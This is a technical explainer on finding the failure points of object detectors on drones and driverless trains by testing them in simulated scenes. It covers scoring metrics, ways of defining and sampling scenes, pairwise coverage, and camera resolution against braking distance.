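# Testing the object detectors of drones and trains in virtual scenes: how failure points are found

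## Object detectors on drones and trains, and why they are tested in virtual scenes

An object detector is a neural network that takes in a camera image and marks each object it finds with a rectangular box, a class such as "person" or "vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Drones use detectors to look for people and vehicles below them, and developers of driverless trains want to use them to look for obstacles on the track. A detector learns from example images, so engineers cannot tell from its code where it will fail and have to test it. Many of the conditions that matter most are too rare or too dangerous to film, so engineers also test in virtual scenes, which are three-dimensional computer worlds often made with video-game software. There they can put a person on the track, thicken the fog or lower the sun.

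### What a detector puts out and how engineers score it

For each image, a detector outputs candidate boxes, many with low confidence scores. Engineers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and drop every box that scores below it. The remaining errors are misses, where a real object has no matching box, and false alarms, where a box has no matching object. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. On a train, a miss can lead to a collision, and a false alarm can cause an unnecessary emergency stop.

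The usual measure of how well a predicted box matches an object is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person's true box measures 20 by 40 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but lies 5 pixels too far to the side. The boxes share 15 × 40 = 600 square pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Under the common rule that an IoU of 0.5 is enough, the detector has found the person. Under a stricter rule of 0.75, the same box counts as a false alarm and the person as missed. The same 5-pixel shift lowers the IoU much more for small objects, leaving 0.95 for a box of 200 by 400 pixels but only 0.33 for a box of 10 by 20.

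Two ratios sum up a detector's errors over a set of images. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. If the images show 10 people and the detector outputs 8 boxes, 6 of them correct, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. Both change with the confidence threshold, so engineers lower it step by step and plot precision against recall. Roughly the area under this curve is the average precision (AP), a single score that is 1 for a perfect detector. AP50 is the AP when a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding score for railway images, the mean of the AP over several IoU thresholds. Detectors have to find seven classes of object, including people, road vehicles and signals. The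 benchmark has three levels of difficulty, which depend on how large an object is in the image and how much of it is hidden.

Scores of this kind are good for ranking detectors, but they are averages and can hide a serious weakness. If 2 per cent of the people in a test set stand in fog and the detector misses all of them, recall falls by two percentage points at most. Someone deciding whether a drone may land in fog needs to know that those misses occurred in fog. A failure point is a scene, or a region of scene conditions, in which the detector misses objects or reports false ones more often than is acceptable. In this example, people in fog are a failure point even though the overall score is good.

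### A landing site and a railway track

A drone that loses a critical system in flight may have to land on an unprepared site, and it must first make sure that no people are there. In *Filling the Gaps*, Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center studied this task using PeopleOnGrass, a public collection of 2,900 drone photographs of people on mostly grassy ground, with 13,713 labelled objects, taken from altitudes between 4 and 103 metres. The range of altitudes alone makes the task hard, because an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. A person who spans 100 pixels from 10 metres up spans 10 from 100 metres up, and at that size a detector's box that is off by 5 pixels no longer matches the person. A drone also moves freely in three dimensions and can turn as it flies, so the same person can appear at almost any size and angle.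 From straight above, little more than the head and shoulders is visible.

A train's camera has a much narrower range of views than a drone's, because it looks forward from a fixed height along a route that the operator knows in advance. But a train cannot swerve around an obstacle and takes a long time to stop, whereas a drone in doubt can hover or look for another field as long as its power lasts. At a steady deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a train needs about 62 metres to stop from 40 kilometres per hour and about 990 metres from 160, which is sixteen times the distance for four times the speed. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), the British regulator's guidance for passenger trains without staff on board, therefore calls for obstacle detection to reach further ahead as speed rises, so far as this is reasonably practicable.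 At high speed, the train's detector must detect very small objects, as a drone's must, and do so early enough for braking to help.

How much of this the machine must do depends on the grade of automation (GoA), a scale from 0 to 4 defined in an international standard for urban railways. In GoA1 and GoA2, a driver on board drives or supervises the train. A GoA3 train has no driver, but an attendant on board helps passengers and deals with emergencies. A GoA4 train has no staff on board. The step from GoA2 to GoA3 matters most for obstacle detection. According to the regulator's table of duties, staff are responsible for preventing collisions with obstacles and people up to GoA2, and a technical system takes over from GoA3. The Office of Rail and Road expects that system to be at least as safe as the people it replaces.

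### Driverless trains in late 2026

Driverless metros have existed since the 1970s. As Bätz and colleagues explain, they mostly run on lines that outsiders cannot enter, often with doors along the platform edge, so the system can safely assume that the track is clear. Ordinary railways have level crossings, open platforms and fields on either side. The recent trials on them have made progress, but all of them work within narrow limits.

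The German project AutomatedTrain is the best documented. It ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about 42 million euros from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. According to *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railways' digitalisation programme, a Siemens Mireo train drove itself from its siding to a platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre at no more than 40 kilometres per hour, while a detection system monitored the track and could brake. A second train ran on the Stuttgart suburban network with a Bosch object detection system in shadow mode, meaning that the system processed sensor data but could not control the train. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the company's head of rail infrastructure concludes that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible. The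 trial supports this only for a limited version of the task, because the project excluded passengers and level crossings from the start.

It also did not settle whether a neural network can be trusted with the job. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), an earlier account of the same project, explains that under current standards the partners planned no safety-relevant function based on machine learning. The system reacts the same way to anything on the track without classifying it, partly because this makes approval easier. A follow-on project, RemODtrAIn, adds the AI-based obstacle detection that AutomatedTrain left out. Railway Technology reports that this detection will run in daily service on Berlin's S-Bahn, with vehicle tests planned for 2028, and Siemens describes it as a support system.

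The Czech signalling company AŽD has gone further in one respect, by carrying passengers through open countryside in its experimental railcar EDITA. AŽD states that the railcar covered more than 3,000 kilometres with passengers between April and early October 2025 and stopped only for real obstacles, such as a herd of sheep, a hare and a doe. EDITA does not yet run with an empty cab. RailTarget quotes the company's Zdeněk Chrdle as saying that passengers will have to get used to one in future, and AŽD is working with the authorities on the law that would allow it. The line is about 20 kilometres long and has several unprotected level crossings. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test campaign planned there for early 2026, in which the train has to recognise obstacles and stop in time.

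Elsewhere, the first uses of GoA4 are on short trips between depot and station. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes work led by the Dutch operator Nederlandse Spoorwegen on parking a train and bringing it to the platform. In Switzerland, the Waldenburg Railway plans to run trains unattended inside its new depot by the end of 2026, according to *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains* (Higgins, 2026).

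### Why recorded footage is not enough

The first difficulty with real footage is that it contains few encounters with obstacles. EDITA ran thousands of kilometres over the summer, and AŽD had only a few encounters with animals to report. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one obstacle in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. These must be independent, so hundreds of images of one sheep, filmed over ten seconds, count as only one encounter. Bätz and colleagues point out that a French collection of railway signals has 105,352 images but is in effect much smaller, because so many of them are nearly alike.

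Some rare events are also too dangerous to stage, such as a child stepping in front of a moving train. Researchers can stage milder versions. The German data set RailGoerl24, for example, contains 12,205 images of people and bicycles in staged danger, but all come from one location. In aviation, Rüter and colleagues name close encounters with other aircraft and flights near power lines or forest fires as too risky to record in any quantity.

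Labelling photographs also costs money. To score a detector, engineers need the ground truth, meaning the correct boxes and classes for every image, and people have to add these to photographs by hand. One image in RAIL-BENCH shows 71 people. Annotators could not always separate one person from the next in distant crowds, so the rules allowed them to mark a whole group as one item. They could also flag an object for exclusion when they were unsure what it was. A simulator places the objects itself, so it can compute the ground truth for each one, even if the object is nearly invisible in the image.

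The last difficulty is that real-world conditions occur together, so a tester cannot separate their effects using footage. Fog, for example, tends to come with weak light and wet ground. The drone photographs of Rüter and colleagues have the same problem. The pictures in their high-altitude test set, taken from above 70 metres, all look almost straight down, while those from lower down were taken at various angles. If a detector does worse on the high pictures, the cause may be the altitude, the angle, or both. In a virtual scene, an engineer can raise the camera from 60 to 100 metres and leave everything else unchanged.

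The operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system has to work, tells engineers which conditions to test. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as quoted by Rüter and colleagues, defines the ODD through a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and adds that the range of one may depend on the value of another. For example, a drone might be allowed to search from 100 metres in clear air but only from 40 metres in haze. On the railway, each of AutomatedTrain's limits removes a group of scenes from the test list: no passengers, no level crossings, a maximum speed of 40 kilometres per hour, and a signalling system that already keeps trains apart.

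An ODD also shows where footage is missing. Rüter and colleagues assumed a drone that has to work at up to 103 metres but has training photographs only from below 70 metres, and they tried to fill the gap with synthetic images. EASA suggests synthetic data for such gaps. Railway companies have come to a similar view. The German and French railways contributed to Europe's Rail's *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory* (2025), which describes a simulation environment for regular operation and for accidents and other rare events that testers cannot replicate in real life. Partly because of cost, Digitale Schiene Deutschland runs all early tests in the laboratory and leaves the more expensive field tests to the end.

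*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) shows the kinds of failure a simulator can reveal. One of the systems it describes was meant to land a drone on a printed marker. Using simulation, engineers found without breaking a drone that the system lost the marker from high altitude, in glare, and when branches or shadows covered part of it. The software was a conventional marker-reading program rather than a neural network, but these are still failure points.

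### From VITRO to the present method

The idea predates the neural networks that engineers now test with it. In 2013 and 2014 a group at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology presented VITRO, a set of tools that generated test images to check how robust vision software was. In an article in *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz started from the same complaints about recorded images. Their main complaint was that no collection of recorded images, however large, is guaranteed to cover every relevant difficulty, so such images cannot serve as a basis for certification.

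Their method used a "domain model" to describe which objects could occur in the application, how large they could be and how they could be positioned relative to one another, along with the lighting, weather and camera. To list what could make a scene difficult, the group borrowed HAZOP, a risk analysis method from the chemical industry in which analysts go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if some quantity were missing, too high or too low. In vision, the parts are the light sources, the air, the objects and the camera with its software, and "too much light", for instance, leads to an overexposed image. The resulting catalogue had more than a thousand entries, and a tester picked those that mattered for the task. VITRO then chose scenes spread evenly over all the possible values, removed those that would look nearly the same, and rendered the rest together with their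 ground truth.

The published example is a household robot that had to locate a certain box. The group varied the distance and orientation of the box and plotted each test as a dot, coloured by the robot's confidence if it had found the box and grey if it had not. The plot showed that the confidence score was trustworthy, since large errors did not come with high confidence. It also showed that the robot recognised the box in only a few orientations, which a success rate alone would not have revealed. The group hoped that such results would count towards certification one day, though the article does not support this with a comparison to photographs of a real box. In later work by the group, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues applied the approach to software that has to spot other planes from a light aircraft. A more recent paper, *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image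 Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, July 2026), uses image generators to find the weaknesses of detectors that work on images taken from the air.

Engineers today follow seven steps. First, they define the scene parameters, which are adjustable properties such as object distance, camera height, fog density or sun angle. They often do this with an ontology, a formal description of what can occur in the operational design domain (ODD), which also lets them measure how much of the ODD their tests cover. Second, they build the scenes in a simulator, which supplies the images and the ground truth. Third, they disturb the scenes with fog, blur, noise or a small shift of an object. Fourth, in some projects, they enhance the images with a generative model that makes each one look like a photograph without changing its content. Fifth, they run the detector, and sixth, they judge its output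 by a fixed rule. Seventh, they refine the test by using the failures to choose the next scenes, and sometimes the images for the detector's next round of training. All of these failures occur on virtual images, and a detector may behave differently on real ones, a difference that engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

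## Defining the space of scenes and choosing which to test

An operational design domain (ODD) might state that a locomotive works in German shunting yards in rain, snow and fog. To render a scene, a simulator needs exact values, such as the position of every wagon, the fog density and the angle of the sun. Engineers therefore turn the ODD into scene parameters with possible values, and add constraints on which values can occur together. The resulting space of scenes is nearly always too large to test in full, so they also need a method for choosing which scenes to test.

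### From operating conditions to scene parameters

Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024), in *Knowledge-Based Approach to Generate Scenarios for Testing Highly Automated On-Sight Train Operations*, define the space of scenes for shunting, where a locomotive moves around a yard and the driver has to watch the track. They start from a British standard for automated road vehicles, which divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Because there are few railway recordings, they fill these categories from operating rules, signalling rules, expert knowledge and accident reports. They then sort the contents into seven layers: the track and its signals, fixed objects, temporary changes such as a fallen tree, moving objects, weather and light, digital information such as maps, and the shunting order that tells the locomotive where to go.

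Many combinations of these entries make no sense, so the method also needs rules that exclude cases such as snow at high temperatures or two objects in the same place. The remaining combinations are abstract scenarios, which state only what kinds of objects and relations occur, such as "a person stands on the track ahead of the locomotive in fog". An engineer turns one into a concrete scenario, which a simulator can render, by giving each variable a range and a step size and then picking a value for each.

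Smaller steps produce many more scenes. If the ranges of five parameters are each divided into ten steps, each parameter has 11 values, which gives 11⁵ = 161,051 scenes. Halving the step size gives each parameter 21 values and raises the total to 4,084,101 scenes. But if the steps are too wide, a failure can lie between two tested values and be missed. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon give no general rule for choosing the step size, and they had worked out this last stage only in theory when they published.

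### Ontologies and hazard checklists

The German project KI-LOK, which developed test methods for AI on trains, used an ontology to describe its scenes. *Test and training data generation for object recognition in the railway domain* (Großmann, Grube and colleagues, 2023) proposed listing elements such as tracks, houses, vehicles and signals in an ontology, drawing samples from it and modelling each sample in 3D. The finished version, described in the project's final report, *KI-LOK* (Großmann, Kharma and colleagues, 2024), has five top-level classes: the railway system, actors, scenery, environmental conditions and the technical system. Lower levels inherit properties from higher ones. A person, as an actor, has a position, an orientation and a speed, and also has properties specific to people, such as clothing. The clothing can be plain, floral, checked or camouflage, or a police or track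 worker's uniform.

A program draws an abstract test case from the ontology, fills in the missing values and passes the result to the simulator as a text file. The file sets the time of day and the amount of cloud, rain, snow, lightning, wind, fog and dust. It also specifies the track layout and the positions of trees, people, cars and signals along the track. To produce unusual scenes, testers restrict the ontology to certain elements. For example, they could allow only people in camouflage clothing and only wooded surroundings.

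The project also added estimates of how often objects and conditions occur. Testers can use these to prioritize the combinations that contribute most to the overall risk, because they are common or because a failure would have serious consequences. They can also set a statistical criterion for when they have tested a part of the ODD thoroughly enough. The project tried its tools on a perception system from Hitachi and on versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Großmann and colleagues report that in these tests the systems misread signals, detected lamps that did not exist and generally failed to detect objects reliably in unusual light. The testers used both generated scenes and scenes they had rebuilt by hand, so these findings do not show how much the ontology contributed.

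The hazard catalogue CV-HAZOP, from the Austrian VITRO group, lists what can make an image difficult, whereas an ontology describes everything that can occur, including much that is harmless. *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing* (Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, 2016) describes the catalogue as a measure of coverage. Testers check which of its entries their test images contain. If the catalogue lists overexposure and no test image is overexposed, the test set has a gap, however many images it holds.

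The catalogue does not specify how to build a scene, so the group combined this way of thinking with a model of the domain. For the software that looks for other aircraft from a light aeroplane, testers and developers first agreed to study how the background affects false alarms, and how the type of aircraft and its flight path affect misses. They then limited the aeroplane to flying at 200 to 2,000 metres and 100 to 200 kilometres per hour, in daylight, without rain and outside clouds. A scene can contain up to three flying objects of six types, including an Airbus, a hot-air balloon and a flock of geese, against six kinds of sky and three kinds of ground. Six scenarios, such as a head-on approach or an overtaking aircraft, add their own constraints. For example, an overtaking aircraft has to start behind the camera.

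The group used low-discrepancy sampling to pick values within these limits. A low-discrepancy sequence puts each new point into one of the larger gaps between earlier points, whereas purely random draws leave clusters and gaps. For a distance between 0 and 400 metres, the sequence might begin with 200, 100, 300, 50 and 250. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once, checked each sample against the domain model. If a sample broke a rule, the sampler drew another. After too many failed attempts, the solver tried to construct a valid scene itself. If it found none, the rules contradicted one another.

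The tests led to nine observations about the software. Most of the false alarms occurred over cities, slow objects were harder to detect than fast ones, and the software never found the geese. The group could back up eight of the nine with real recordings or with the way the software worked. For example, the software filtered out small specks as noise, and each goose was a small speck. An explanation of this kind is weaker evidence than a recorded failure. The finding about slow objects led the group to recheck its own recordings, and it found a hovering drone that the software had missed. That clip was unlabelled because nobody had thought it important. Its discovery shows that well-chosen virtual scenes can help researchers decide which part of a large archive to check.

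### Drawing scenes from a distribution

Limits and constraints define which scenes are possible, but not how often each should appear in a test. Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets the tester specify both. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) defines a scenario as a probability distribution over scenes, from which a program can draw as many concrete scenes as needed. The line `Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)` puts a car between 20 and 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side, with every position in that rectangle equally likely. Unless the tester specifies otherwise, the car faces along the road.

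Testers can add hard requirements, which hold in every scene, and soft requirements, which hold with at least a chosen probability. The hard requirement `require car2 can see ego` admits only scenes in which the camera car is in the second car's field of view. With the soft form `require[0.5]`, Scenic enforces a condition in a random half of its draws, so the condition holds in at least half of the scenes. By default, Scenic also imposes hard requirements that objects lie inside the scene, are visible to the camera and do not overlap.

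Scenic uses rejection sampling to meet the requirements. It draws a complete scene, discards it if it breaks a requirement, and draws again. This preserves the intended probabilities, but it is slow when the requirements are strict, because most draws are discarded, and it never ends when they are impossible to meet. In the scenarios that Fremont and colleagues tried, finding a valid scene took at most several hundred draws, or a few seconds. Removing regions where an object could not fit, such as strips too close to the edge of the road, could cut the number of draws to a third or less.

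The group tested the car detector squeezeDet on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained it on 4,000 generated images of one to four cars, then wrote two versions of the scenario, one at noon in sunshine and one at midnight in rain. Precision fell from 85.7 per cent in the good conditions to 72.8 in the bad ones, while recall barely changed, from 94.3 to 92.8. The detector found nearly as many of the cars on rainy nights but made many more false detections. Because the time of day and the weather changed together, separating their effects would take two more scenarios, noon with rain and midnight without. The group also used Scenic to vary the scene around a single failure, a method discussed later with feedback loops.

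A later version of Scenic can also describe three-dimensional scenes and events over time. In an example from *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023), a self-driving car approaches a junction where it has to give way. Scenic places buildings along the other road partly at random and keeps only the scenes in which a crossing car stays hidden until it is close.

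The meaning of a test's failure rate depends on the distribution from which its scenes are drawn. If scenes occur as often in the test as in operation, the test's failure rate estimates the failure rate in operation, apart from the sim-to-real gap. Testers looking for failures usually prefer to include more rainy nights, for example, than occur in operation. The test then finds more failures, but its overall failure rate no longer describes operation unless the tester weights the results to match how often each kind of scene occurs there.

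### Solving for a scene

Some scenes depend on exact timing, and random draws will rarely produce them. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center describe such scenes with Traffic Sequence Charts, which are drawings with a mathematical meaning. Each chart shows a series of traffic situations in frames, like a comic strip. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) explains how to read them. If a green car is drawn to the left of a white one, the largest x-coordinate of the green car's outline must be smaller than the smallest x-coordinate of the white car's. The distance between symbols on the page has no meaning, so an engineer who wants to fix a distance adds a labelled line.

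*A Scenario-Based Simulation Framework for Testing of Highly Automated Railway Systems* (Wild, Becker and colleagues, 2025) includes a chart for a level crossing without barriers. At the start, the train is at least 200 metres from the crossing and a road user is 100 metres from it. When the train is between 30 and 70 metres away, the road user is blocking the crossing, stays there for 15 seconds and then leaves. A solver treats these statements as equations and inequalities and computes positions for the train and the road user that satisfy them all. Because the chart leaves values open, it has infinitely many solutions, which can differ in difficulty. A train that runs at the example's limit of 30 kilometres per hour and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop. It can stop in time if it first detects the road user at 70 metres, but not if it does so at 30 metres.

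The train under test may not keep to the computed timetable. If its software brakes early, the road user could be gone before the train arrives, and the test would show nothing. Wild and colleagues therefore let the simulation speed up or slow down the timetable to match the train. In their trial, the positions of the train and road user stayed within about 12 centimetres of the plan. The train stopped for the blocked crossing and drove on once it was clear. The trial supports the method of producing scenes, but it is not evidence about camera-based detectors, because the train's simple controller relied on a simulated laser scanner and a person judged the outcome by watching.

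The same group's concept paper, *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* (Wild, Becker and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to perception. The fixed surroundings come from recordings of the real line, and the moving objects come from charts. According to the paper, a solver can find sequences of events that no list of ready-made manoeuvres contains. The solutions have no probabilities attached, however, so it remains unknown how often a train would meet a scene in which a failure was found.

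### Covering every pair of conditions

When a test has a few values per parameter but too many combinations to run, engineers can use combinatorial testing, which chooses scenes so that every pair of values from different parameters occurs together at least once. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a train's detector finds a person on the track, and varies five parameters with four values each. Testing every combination would take 4⁵ = 1,024 scenes. The five parameters form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 pairs of values to cover. The following 16 scenes cover them all.

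| Scene | Distance | Fog | Light | Clothing | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 m | none | noon | orange | standing |
| 2 | 25 m | light | low sun | grey | lying |
| 3 | 25 m | medium | dusk | black | walking |
| 4 | 25 m | dense | night | white | crouching |
| 5 | 50 m | none | low sun | white | walking |
| 6 | 50 m | light | noon | black | crouching |
| 7 | 50 m | medium | night | grey | standing |
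| 8 | 50 m | dense | dusk | orange | lying |
| 9 | 100 m | none | dusk | grey | crouching |
| 10 | 100 m | light | night | orange | walking |
| 11 | 100 m | medium | noon | white | lying |
| 12 | 100 m | dense | low sun | black | standing |
| 13 | 200 m | none | night | black | lying |
| 14 | 200 m | light | dusk | white | standing |
| 15 | 200 m | medium | low sun | orange | crouching |
| 16 | 200 m | dense | noon | grey | walking |

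Dense fog, for instance, appears once with each distance, kind of light, colour and posture. Each of the 16 scenes contains ten pairs of settings, which makes 160 in total. There are exactly 160 pairs to cover, so no pair occurs twice and a smaller set would miss some.

The saving grows with the number of parameters. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied the method at Bosch to a child crossing the road in front of a car. Their ten parameters, including time of day, fog, road surface and the contrast between person and background, allow 11,520 combinations. Requiring wet or icy roads to reflect light reduces this to 9,216. A free program called PICT covered every pair of parameter values with 21 tests. Of the 321 possible pairs, 21 randomly chosen tests missed about 28 on average and 50 missed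 about 3, and even 100 sometimes missed one or two. The group's eight existing scenes covered 175 pairs, and PICT added 15 more scenes to cover the rest.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more conditions together. For example, a detector might lose people in white clothing only when a low sun lights up dense fog behind them. In the table, dense fog and a low sun occur together in scene 12, where the person wears black. Dense fog and white clothing occur together in scene 4, at night, and a low sun and white clothing in scene 5, in clear air. The detector would therefore pass all 16 scenes despite the fault. The five parameters allow 640 combinations of three values, of which the table contains only 160. Covering all of them takes at least 64 scenes. In the Bosch example, the number of tests rises from 21 for pairs to 73 for triples and 210 for combinations of four.

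The usual argument for testing pairs of conditions, but not larger combinations, comes from conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies, including some on spacecraft and medical devices, in which many errors depended on one input or a combination of two. This is plausible for programs where two conditions trigger a branch that contains a fault. It is unclear how well the finding applies to neural networks, which have no such branches. Fog, darkness and distance can each weaken the image a little and together hide a person.

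Covering a pair of conditions with one scene does not test it thoroughly. "Dense fog, low sun" describes countless images, with different backgrounds and positions, and a detector may succeed on one and fail on the next. Using a single scene per pair is a quick way to look for gross weaknesses. When the detector fails on a scene, any of the scene's ten pairs might be responsible, so the tester has to change one condition at a time to find the cause.

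### Narrow domains and simple obstacles

Another way to keep the number of scenes manageable is to make the domain smaller. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (December 2025), Schäfer and Cichon divide an ODD into narrow pieces, which they call micro-ODDs (µODDs), and test these one by one. Their vehicle is a shunting locomotive in a virtual copy of the Munich North yard. Its only task is to drive from a dead-end track through a group of switches to track 112 and stop there. The sky is clear, the time is between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and the locomotive handles no other wagons.

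Schäfer and Cichon also simplify the obstacles, using plain cubes in place of people, rabbits and fallen branches. As in the AutomatedTrain project, the locomotive should brake for anything in its way without classifying it. The cube's edge ranges from 0.5 metres, the size of the smallest object the system has to recognise, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon, and increases in steps of 0.5 metres. With one run without a cube, this makes seven runs for each of eight variations of the scene, or 56 runs. The outcome is whether the locomotive crashes or stops safely. If the cube is on a neighbouring track, the locomotive should drive on.

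KaITrain, the software under test, finds obstacles by grouping the points from a simulated laser scanner into clusters and checking whether any cluster reaches into the space that the train needs. It does not use a neural network for this. It detected cubes smaller than 2 metres on the train's own track, but detection became intermittent as the cubes approached that size. With the default settings, the software no longer recognised larger cubes as objects. A tester who tried only the smallest obstacles, assuming that larger ones are easier to detect, would have missed this fault.

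The other faults had little to do with sensing. When a cube stood beside the track, the locomotive stopped unnecessarily because its digital map had only 27 points for the 1.5-kilometre route, so the curves were misplaced. With no cube, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. Such basic faults are easier to recognise in clear weather on a short route than in a test that also varies fog and traffic. The study is less informative about camera-based detectors, which look for the classes they were trained on. A detector trained on people and vehicles may correctly ignore a cube.

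In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) also began with a small space, for a drone that surveys a mine. They chose five properties with two values each: whether the drone has to turn a corner, whether an obstacle lies in its path, whether part of the route runs near a wall, whether the mine is lit or completely dark, and whether a person is present. This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. They measure situation coverage, the share of these situations that the tests have included. The program picks a situation at random, ticks it off on a grid, flies the drone through a simulated mine, and checks that it doesn't collide with anything and that it slows down near people.

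In total darkness, the drone flew some distance and turned a corner with the help of its depth camera, but then hit a bar. The group also planted three faults to check that the method detects them: a three-second delay in detecting people, a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and a looser rule for when the drone has reached its next waypoint. The method recorded violations caused by all three, but three faults are a small sample, and each had a large effect on the flight.

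Picking situations at random is simple but produces repeats. If all 32 are equally likely, it takes about 130 flights on average to cover them all, compared with 32 when working through the list. Even testing all 32 would leave much untested, since lighting has only two values here and a detector might fail in the half-light between them. The group's description of the mine also includes dust, moisture, airflow and methane, and leads to thousands of combinations.

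### Whether a list can cover an open environment

All these methods start from a list that somebody has written, and the world contains things that nobody thought to include. If the list has no entry for a mattress on the track, tests can cover the whole list without including one. Researchers largely accept this. Proma and colleagues call the space of situations limitless. Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023), in *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, consider it infeasible to test every scenario that a train could meet, which is why testers work within an ODD. Researchers disagree about how much these omissions matter and what can reduce them.

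Murschitz and colleagues reply that an explicit list at least makes the limits of a test known. Anyone can see from the list that their aircraft tests contained no rain, whereas gaps in a large collection of recordings are much harder to spot. They add that no one can calculate coverage without defined parameters and limits. These are good reasons to write the list down, but a written list can still be incomplete, and the group could not determine how many faults its tests had missed.

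A second reply is to restrict operation to the conditions the tests cover. Wild and colleagues argue that a system in an open environment must notice when it leaves its ODD and then stop or hand over control. This is reasonable for gradual changes such as thickening fog, because a train can measure visibility and slow down. It works less well for an unfamiliar object, because the system must first detect the object to know that something is wrong.

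Scenes are often easier to define for trains than for drones because engineers know a train's line in advance and can model its actual bridges, signals and trees. The list of fixed objects for that line can be close to complete, at least until the vegetation grows or someone puts up a new building. Engineers can't list in advance all the people, animals and vehicles that might get onto the track. For a rescue drone that may have to land in any field, they can't list even the fixed objects.

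Schäfer and Cichon propose using cubes to represent unknown obstacles. They argue that a test with named objects is easy to understand but always incomplete, whereas a range of simple volumes could represent most obstacles without naming them. This is the most direct answer to the objection, provided that the system reacts to anything solid. Even then, obstacles differ in more than size. A cable across the track or a sheet of plastic has little in common with a cube, and a laser scanner may receive very few points from the cable or the sheet. The argument does not work for a detector that recognises only learned classes, because detecting a cube would not show that it can detect a mattress.

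The objection is therefore strongest against using coverage as proof of safety. A detector that passes every scene on a list may still fail on others, so showing that it is safe in open operation takes other evidence. The objection is much weaker against the search for failures. If a detector misses a person in white clothing in sunlit fog, that result is useful even though the list left out the mattress. Testers can also add a parameter when an accident report or a trial run reveals a condition they had overlooked. A program such as PICT will then keep the existing tests and add those needed to cover the new pairs.

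## Building the scene: objects, viewpoint and labels

To test a detector on a concrete scenario, engineers need a 3D world, a virtual camera, and a correct bounding box for every object in the image. Mistakes in any of these can distort the test. For example, a detector may miss a person because the 3D model is crude or the camera has too few pixels, rather than because of the conditions being tested.

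### From a list of values to an image

The German and French railways went through all the steps to simulate a van blocking a track in Hamburg. According to Europe's Rail, the engineers started from real footage of the S-Bahn line between Rothenburgsort and Bergedorf and picked a spot at a canal bridge. They laid the virtual track along GPS coordinates and modelled the surroundings to match the footage. To set the daylight, the simulator calculates the sun's position from the hour (15), the day of the year (60), the latitude and the longitude, which here puts the sun roughly 20 degrees above the horizon.

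Each object in the scene is a mesh, a surface made of many small polygons, with textures that give it colour and materials that determine how it reflects light. The team listed possible obstacles, largely from train drivers' incident reports, and chose four: a van, a supermarket trolley, a stack of pallets and a rock. The team had to correct some models that initially had no textures, because a detector's result on a plain grey van would have been useless.

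The virtual camera copies a Sony sensor with a 50-millimetre lens and is mounted on top of the train's front. At the full resolution of 2,896 by 1,876 pixels, one image is about 15 megabytes, so three cameras at 30 images per second produce 1.35 gigabytes every second. The simulation lagged at this rate, so the team recorded most of its sensor data at 1,544 by 1,032 pixels. If the camera's field of view stays the same, this shrinks every object to 55 per cent of its height in pixels, which hardly matters for a van close to the train but can cause a detector to miss a distant person.

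### How many pixels a person fills

An object's height in the image follows from a simple proportion:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the horizontal angle of view. Diaz, D'Amico and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Railway Domain Adaptation for LiDAR-based 3D Detection*, rendered level crossings with two cameras, both 2,464 pixels wide. The 90-degree camera has a focal length of 1,232 pixels, and the 30-degree camera has a focal length of about 4,600. Their trains start 350 metres from the crossing, where a person 1.7 metres tall is 6 pixels high in the wide view and 22 in the narrow one.

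To brake in time, a train has to detect the person from at least its braking distance, which is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. At a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, a more cautious value than the 1 used earlier, the braking distance is about 551 metres from 100 kilometres per hour and 1,411 metres from 160. A drone can detect the person from much closer and still avoid them, but from straight above only the head and shoulders are visible, and they measure about 0.5 metres across. The table compares a camera with a focal length of 4,000 pixels with one of 960 pixels, which *SynDRA* (D'Amico, Nesti and colleagues, 2025) used for a set of synthetic railway images.

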